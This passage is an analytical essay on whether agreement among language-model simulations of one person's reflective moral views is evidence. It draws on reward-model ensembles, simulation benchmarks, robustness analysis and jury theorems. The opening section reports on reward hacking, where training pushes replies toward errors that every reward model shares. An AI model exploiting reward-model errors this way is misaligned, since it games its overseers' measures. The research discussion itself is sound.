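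All the reward models rated these changes as improvements, so averaging their scores gave no protection. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes replies into areas where all the reward models "erroneously extrapolate in the same manner".

So average agreement can fall while the models still share a few damaging errors. If five reward models all overrate the same one in every thousand replies, a reply drawn at random will almost never be one of these, but a search through thousands of replies for the highest score will probably find one.

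Simply averaging separate simulations of Joan involves no such search. A user would introduce one by generating a thousand conclusions and keeping the one that an ensemble of simulated Joans found most convincing. A simulated reflector might do something similar on its own if it kept the most persuasive argument at each step of a long reflection. If all the models overrate neat arguments, such a search would favour them whether or not Joan would.

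These reward models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and all were trained on samples of one collection of web text. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, and models trained on historical texts might share even fewer. Still, the comparison suggests that differences introduced early in training help more than those introduced at the end.

### Where simulated people go wrong

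GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished survey experiments well, but those experiments were new examples of a familiar type. Newer benchmarks measure how well language models simulate people across a wider range of tasks.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 datasets and had 45 models predict what share of a group would choose each answer. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting an equal share for every option. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. Scores tended to rise with model size, so newer models may do better, but scores varied greatly between tasks.

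| Dataset | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion surveys (OpinionQA) | 67.2 | 64.3 | 60.9 |
| Moral dilemmas (MoralMachineClassic) | 70.7 | 59.1 | 44.0 |
| Risky choices (Choices13k) | 5.5 | −12.2 | 10.8 |
| Moral dilemmas (MoralMachine) | −38.2 | −47.7 | −28.2 |

The difference in scores between the two rows of moral dilemmas is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity. Hu and colleagues attribute the poor MoralMachine scores to a general difficulty in simulating choices as opposed to stated opinions, though the good scores on the other set of dilemmas don't fit that explanation well. The two sets may also differ in format or in how divided people were.

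All five top models scored below zero on MoralMachine. The average of their predictions could not have scored worse than their mean score of −36, and it could have scored much better if the models had erred in different directions. Their separate scores aren't enough to tell whether they did.

More reasoning did not reliably help. Claude's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it reasoned first, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation is a poor match for people's quick answers. If so, we can learn little from this result about reflective views, which depend on careful deliberation.

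Describing a particular group made predictions worse on questions that divide groups, by 1.2 points when the group was described by gender and 9.9 points when it was described by religious practice. Hu and colleagues chose the questions with the largest group differences, so the typical loss is probably smaller. The loss is still a concern for Joan because her profile would include how often she goes to church.

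*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides a cleaner test of individual predictions. Four models predicted real respondents' answers from their demographic profiles. The researchers compared these predictions with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On ten questions about American attitudes, the best models only matched the table's accuracy of 59%. On 16 questions about values in 63 countries, models that gave a single answer were right 17% to 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the table.

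The apparent steep decline on less familiar populations is in exact matches, which are hard to get on the ten-point scales used for most of the questions about values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no extra decline when measured by average distance from the true answer. It was about 11% worse than the table on American attitudes and 6% worse on values across countries, although the American figure covers only the few questions with ordered answers.

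The models' answers also depended far more on demographics than people's answers do. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. All four models, from two model families, exaggerated in this way, and larger models were not reliably better. Chen and colleagues warn that such errors "do not average out" across many decisions. These errors probably wouldn't average out across the four models either, since they all exaggerated in the same direction.

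Giving more weight to a stereotyped reading of Joan's profile could make the estimate worse, as with a misread letter, so stereotyping is a different problem from a low w. But Chen and colleagues tested only demographic profiles, and Joan's letters might correct a stereotype that her age and votes would otherwise trigger.

### Whether errors become more alike

The claim that error correlation rises on unfamiliar questions has the weakest support of the three. The correlation fell in the weather data. Reward models agreed less overall, though they shared some serious errors. Manrique and colleagues found that the models that failed on Colombian law usually chose the same wrong option, but showing a rise would require the same measurement on a better-documented legal system. The benchmarks of simulated people also show shared weaknesses, but they don't show that these weaknesses become more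 common as questions become less familiar.

The arithmetic gives a firmer prediction for repeated draws from one model. When there is less evidence about Joan, the shared prior accounts for more of each draw's error, so the correlation between errors rises unless the scatter also grows. For different models, whether the correlation rises also depends on how much their priors differ.

A user could test part of this with questionnaires from a few dozen people like Joan. The ensemble would predict a person's hidden answer about animals from their full record, then again after the user removed every other answer and letter that mentions animals. Comparing the predictions would show how the error, the gain from averaging and the error correlation change as w falls. The test would imitate a subject on which a person has left no record, though it could not reproduce the effects of years of reflection.

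## What agreement among simulations is evidence of

Suppose a user gives nine models Joan's letters and asks whether, after long reflection, she would want people to intervene in nature to relieve wild animals' suffering. All nine say yes. They may have worked out from the letters what she would conclude, or something they share, such as similar training text or tuning, may lead them to say yes for almost anybody. The user can't tell which from the agreement alone, because the answers would be the same either way.

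### The odds behind a unanimous yes

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the answers support a yes. It is the probability of getting those answers if yes is correct, divided by the probability of getting them if yes is wrong. The user multiplies their starting odds by this ratio to get their new odds.

Suppose the models are independent and each is right with probability 0.7, whichever answer is correct. The probability of nine yeses is then 0.7⁹ (about 4%) if Joan would favour intervening and 0.3⁹ (about 0.002%) if she would oppose it. The ratio is (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1.

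Now suppose there is an even chance that one shared lean fixes all nine answers, and that the lean is itself right 70% of the time. The two probabilities become:

- if yes is correct, 0.5 × 0.7⁹ + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.370
- if yes is wrong, 0.5 × 0.3⁹ + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.150

The ratio falls to about 2.5 to 1. If the lean produces a yes half the time regardless of the truth, 0.5 replaces both the final 0.7 and the final 0.3, and the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.

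| Source of the nine answers | Nine yeses if yes is correct | Nine yeses if yes is wrong | Ratio | Confidence in yes, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 4.0% | 0.002% | 2,050 | 99.95% |
| Even chance of a lean that is right 70% of the time | 37.0% | 15.0% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Even chance of an uninformative lean | 27.0% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 52% |

The ratio falls so far because unanimity is evidence of a shared lean. Independent models of this accuracy would all agree only about 4% of the time, whereas models with a shared lean always would, so nine identical answers raise the probability of the lean from 50% to 96%. If the lean is uninformative, nine yeses are even weaker evidence than a single yes from a model picked at random, which would favour yes by 1.5 to 1.

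The result also doesn't depend on starting with an even chance of a lean. Even a 1% chance of an uninformative lean reduces the ratio from 2,050 to about 9. Real leans are rarely this absolute, but when Kohli's nine judges all agreed on a sentence pair, they were right 91% of the time, or odds of about 10 to 1. If their errors had been independent, the odds would have been thousands to one.

As a unanimous panel grows, the ratio approaches the odds that the shared lean is right, which are 2.3 to 1 if the lean is right 70% of the time and 19 to 1 if it is right 95% of the time. Trusting a unanimous panel therefore mostly means trusting whatever its members have in common.

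### Agreement among false models

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar inference. Scientists often study something with several simplified models, none of them strictly true, and become more confident in a result when the models agree on it. This method is called robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, describes this line as something of a shibboleth among the method's supporters.

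A standard example is a simple mathematical model of predators and prey, in which a poison that kills both leaves more prey and fewer predators than before. Various other models with different simplifications give the same result. All of these models assume that more predators mean fewer prey and that more prey mean more predators, so the result seems to come from that assumption.

*A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (Orzack and Sober, 1993) objects to this kind of reasoning. According to the summary in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993), a result that all the models imply must be true if we know that one of the models is true. If all the models are false, or we don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result. According to *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2006), Orzack and Sober considered the method a nonempirical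 form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. The same objection applies to simulated reflection, because running a model on Joan another thousand times involves no new observation of her.

Levins replied that a useful model is partly true and partly false. Each model combines a core C, which all the models share, with a part V that varies between them. If C implies the result when combined with each plausible version of V, then C implies the result on its own. Agreement shows which part of the models the result depends on. Scientists use observation to choose the core and to test its predictions.

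For the nine simulations of Joan, V includes the wording of the prompt and whatever differs between the models. If every developer's model answers yes under every wording, the user can reasonably conclude that the answer does not depend on those details. This is useful because the form of a question can affect a model's answer a lot. But C includes Joan's letters, which the user has good reason to rely on, and the models' shared prior, which nobody has checked. The user can't tell from the agreement whether the letters or the prior produced the yes.

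### Scales, climate models and juries

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, discusses the broader practice of using several different means to triangulate on the same thing. For instance, we can both see and feel that a coin is round, which is part of why we take its shape to belong to the coin. He also warns that a result can falsely seem robust when the methods behind it are less independent than people suppose.

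Harris gives a case in which the inference works. Someone steps on several scales from different manufacturers and suppliers, and they all show 300 pounds. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they were all faulty in the same way, whereas a weight of 300 pounds would explain every reading. Weight causes a scale's reading, but theoretical models have no such causal connection to the facts they describe. Harris therefore argues that the truth of a conclusion doesn't by itself explain why different models reach it. Someone who infers truth from agreement also has to explain why these models would agree on the conclusion if it were true.

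Part of such an explanation is available for Joan. Her reflective view can't affect any simulation, because she will never do the reflecting. But her character shaped her letters and would also shape her reflection, so a simulation that interprets the letters well can provide some evidence of where she would end up. The shared prior may also carry some information, if people like Joan usually end up where the models predict. The user doesn't know how much the letters and the prior each contributed to the nine yeses.

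Climate models are a closer parallel than scales, since research groups borrow equations, simplifications and computer code from one another. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considered three things that agreement among them might justify:

- inferring that a hypothesis about future climate change is probably true;
- becoming significantly more confident in it;
- regarding a claim to have evidence for it as more secure.

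She concluded that, on the arguments she examined, agreement among the models of the time justified none of them. Her criticism applies only to the inference from agreement, so other evidence can still support the hypotheses. Nine simulations of Joan are in a worse position because they have no equivalent of the past temperatures that climate scientists can compare their models with.

Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement is a reliable sign only when the hypotheses under consideration exclude one another. He doesn't think the models are to blame when it is unreliable. If he is right, the user should avoid asking whether Joan would give "some" weight to wild animals, because a yes is compatible with almost any weight above zero. Asking whether the weight would be below 40 or above 60 would at least offer answers that exclude each other. Agreement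 would then be easier to interpret, but a bias shared by the simulations could still determine which answer they agree on.

Jury theory helps to locate the dependence. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's theorem requires the truth about the defendant to be the latest common cause of the jurors' votes. In most trials, a body of evidence that every juror has seen comes between the truth and the votes. If a forged letter makes an innocent man look guilty, careful jurors may all convict him, whether there are twelve of them or twelve hundred.

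Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions*, distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the one that applies depends on the causal network behind people's opinions. In their approach to jury theorems, votes can be independent once we hold fixed all their common causes, not only the correct answer. For the nine models, those causes are Joan's letters and everything the models share from training. Once these are fixed, any remaining differences between the models may be independent. But the calculation that gave 2,050 to 1 requires independence when only the correct answer is fixed. It also requires each model to be right 70% of the time, which fails if the common causes lead the models toward the wrong answer on this question.

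### When convergence might be a sign of truth

The best reply to the sceptics is that capable models might agree about ethics because they have all learned something true. Two astronomers who have never met will likewise agree about the next eclipse because they both study the same moon.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues made a claim of this sort about how neural networks represent the world, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks improve, the networks increasingly agree about which things are similar, even when one has learned from images and another from text. Both might place an orange closer to a lemon than to a lorry, for example. The researchers suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

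Kim and colleagues later tested models' answers and found that more accurate models also seemed to share more of their mistakes. So even if capable models are converging on reality in general, they can still agree on a wrong answer to a particular question.

The comparison with oranges is also hard to extend to ethics. A photograph and a written description of an orange are produced differently, but both depend on the orange. The moral text in training data all comes from people, and nobody has data that records moral facts independently of human opinion. Models could therefore converge on an accurate summary of what people write about wild animals without learning anything about how much wild animals matter. A defender can answer that people's moral opinions may depend on moral facts, just as their descriptions of oranges depend on oranges. This is a serious answer, but it assumes that there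 are moral facts and that people are reasonably good at detecting them.

Agreement would be stronger evidence if the models started from different views. Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1913 begins with a very different view of animals, reasons at length, and reaches the same conclusion as nine current models. Shared training text would then explain less of the agreement, though humans would still have written both sets of text. If the old model reached that conclusion only after further tuning by a modern model, the agreement would be very weak evidence.

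### What a mistake would be

How much the reply helps depends on what the simulations are supposed to get right, and theories of ethics disagree about that. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in their handbook chapter on jury theorems that these theorems assume an objectively correct alternative exists.

A moral realist holds that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. For a realist, if nine capable models agree about wild animals, their agreement can be evidence that their answer is true, provided they are good enough at moral reasoning. It doesn't matter much whether the answer came from Joan's letters. If Joan would reject it even after a thousand years of thought, the models may have misjudged Joan but still be right about the animals.

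A realist who wants to know what Joan would conclude needs a further premise, which is that reflection would lead her to the truth. Suppose, with invented figures, that the models' shared answer is right about the moral question with probability 0.9, and that Joan would reach the right answer with probability 0.8. If these are independent, the models' answer matches hers either when both are right or when both are wrong:

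0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

So even very good moral judges can be fairly poor predictors of one person's reflective view.

Firth's ideal observer is no particular person, so on his theory the models' answer is mistaken if a fully informed, impartial observer would not share it. Agreement among models would then be evidence for their answer if they reason as such an observer would. Joan's letters are mostly irrelevant here too, because the observer has no personal stake in the countryside she loves.

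On an ideal-adviser view like Railton's, the standard is what an improved version of Joan would want for Joan. Applied to moral views, this makes a simulation mistaken whenever it departs from where her own reflection would lead, even if every wise person in history would agree with the simulation. Agreement among the models is evidence only if their answers track her reflection in particular. Suppose the same nine models also answer yes for her neighbour the gamekeeper, for a slaughterhouse owner and for a Buddhist monk. A realist might find this encouraging, but on an ideal-adviser view it suggests that the models' answers don't depend on whom they are simulating, unless there is some reason to think that all four people would converge.

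On this view, there may also be no correct answer. If Joan's conclusion would depend on the order of her reading, and no order is better than another, nine unanimous votes can't be right about which conclusion is hers. They would be misleading, because they would hide that her reflection could have led her to a different conclusion.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Even if unanimity among the models proves nothing, an ensemble can still reveal disagreement. If five models predict that Joan would favour intervening and four predict that she would oppose it, anyone who had seen only one of those answers should become less confident in it on learning of the split. The question is unsettled, either because some models simulate her more accurately than others or because her own reflection could lead to different conclusions.

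Kohli's data show that this alarm can work. When the nine judges disagreed in any way, their majority verdict was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% when they were unanimous. The judges also tended to disagree more on sentence pairs that divided people, though that correlation was only about 0.30. From these figures, one can work out how the alarm did on the 1,000 sentence pairs:

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
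|---|---|---|
| Some judges disagreed (alarm) | 430 | 251 |
| All judges agreed (no alarm) | 290 | 29 |

The alarm caught about 90% of the panel's 280 errors, but it also went off for 430 correct answers. It was therefore a reason to examine the verdict more closely, but hardly enough to reject it.

The alarm could perform much worse on Joan, because it can't detect an error that every member makes. In the example with the shared lean, it never goes off when the lean is present. The 29 missed errors on sentence pairs show that this happens in practice, and models from different developers also agree on many moral verdicts. The alarm could fail to go off when the user most needs it, on a subject such as wild animals, which Joan's letters don't cover and on which the models may all lean towards care.

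The example implies that a little disagreement is reassuring. If a shared lean would have fixed all nine answers, a split of seven to two rules it out. The seven yeses then outweigh the two noes by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 for a unanimous yes. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because a weaker lean could easily leave two dissenters, and unanimous verdicts were more accurate than divided ones in Kohli's study. Still, there is reason to be suspicious when nine simulations agree on a question Joan's record barely touches, as there would be if nine witnesses gave word-for-word identical statements.

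A user who raises the sampling temperature to make disagreement a more sensitive warning sign can make it useless, because answers will then vary more on every question, including those the model understands well. Disagreement is more informative when all the models are answering carefully, or when it persists after the user rewords the question. In those cases, it is sensible to report the range of answers, look for more evidence about Joan, or ask her about the considerations that divide the models, instead of taking the mean without mentioning the disagreement.

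### Changing the person

Nine thermometers stuck at 20 degrees will agree in a room at 20 degrees, but putting them in a fridge would quickly show that they are stuck. Wimsatt discusses a similar idea, discriminant validity, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske developed in 1959. Researchers who find that several methods agree should check that the methods respond to what they are supposed to measure.

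For a simulated reflector, the equivalent of the fridge is a different person. The user alters Joan's recorded views, runs the whole ensemble again, and checks whether the conclusion changes. One version might keep her age, job and votes but remove her concern for dogs and farm animals, and add several letters in which she calls predation and starvation a proper part of nature. The user could also run the ensemble with no record at all to get a rough estimate of the models' prior. The table shows what to expect if Joan's real record supports a yes.

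| Record the models receive | Answer if they follow the record | Answer if a shared lean fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Joan's real record | Yes | Yes |
| Same record with a different name and home town | Yes | Yes |
| Record with her views on animals and nature reversed | No | Yes |
| No record | Whatever the prior favours | Yes |

Schupbach's account of robustness helps explain why the third row is worth more than another hundred runs on the real record. On his account, a new test is usefully different from the old ones if it can eliminate a rival explanation of their agreement. A no about the altered Joan would do this because it fits only one of the two explanations, while another model's yes about the real Joan fits both.

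Asking the models why they answered yes is a weaker test than deleting Joan's letter about the dog shelter and seeing whether they still say yes. Machidon and colleagues, who compared models' moral reasons with people's, warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Nine models could all quote the letter even if they would have said yes without it.

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Suppose the models' average estimate of Joan's weight for wild animals is 60, and careful human readers think the altered letters should lower it by 40 points. If the average falls by only 10, the letters have about a quarter of the influence those readers think they should. This measurement is rough because human readers can misjudge the letters too.

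Models can pass the test and still be wrong. They may be responding to a stereotype, like the models that greatly exaggerated how much people's political views affect their confidence in banks. Changing details that shouldn't matter, such as Joan's name, can expose some of these stereotypes. The models may also all misread the letters in the same way, in which case their conclusion will change whenever the letters do but be wrong each time. A conclusion that stays the same is therefore more informative than one that changes, at least when the change to the letters should have mattered.

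The test is stricter with real people, because their hidden answers are known. Suppose a user hides one moral answer in each of 100 people's questionnaires, and 70 of those people gave the answer that the models favour when they have no record. An ensemble that ignored the questionnaires would be unanimous every time and right about 70 people. That accuracy would look respectable, and it matches the 70% in the example with the informative lean.

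The other 30 people show the difference. The ensemble that ignores the record would be wrong about all of them, while a majority vote among nine independent models that are each right 70% of the time would be right about roughly 27. If an ensemble is unanimous and correct about people whose opinions differ from its prior, its unanimous answer about Joan's present opinions deserves some trust. For her reflective view, the user would need to test the ensemble on 30 people who had reflected and reached views the models didn't expect.
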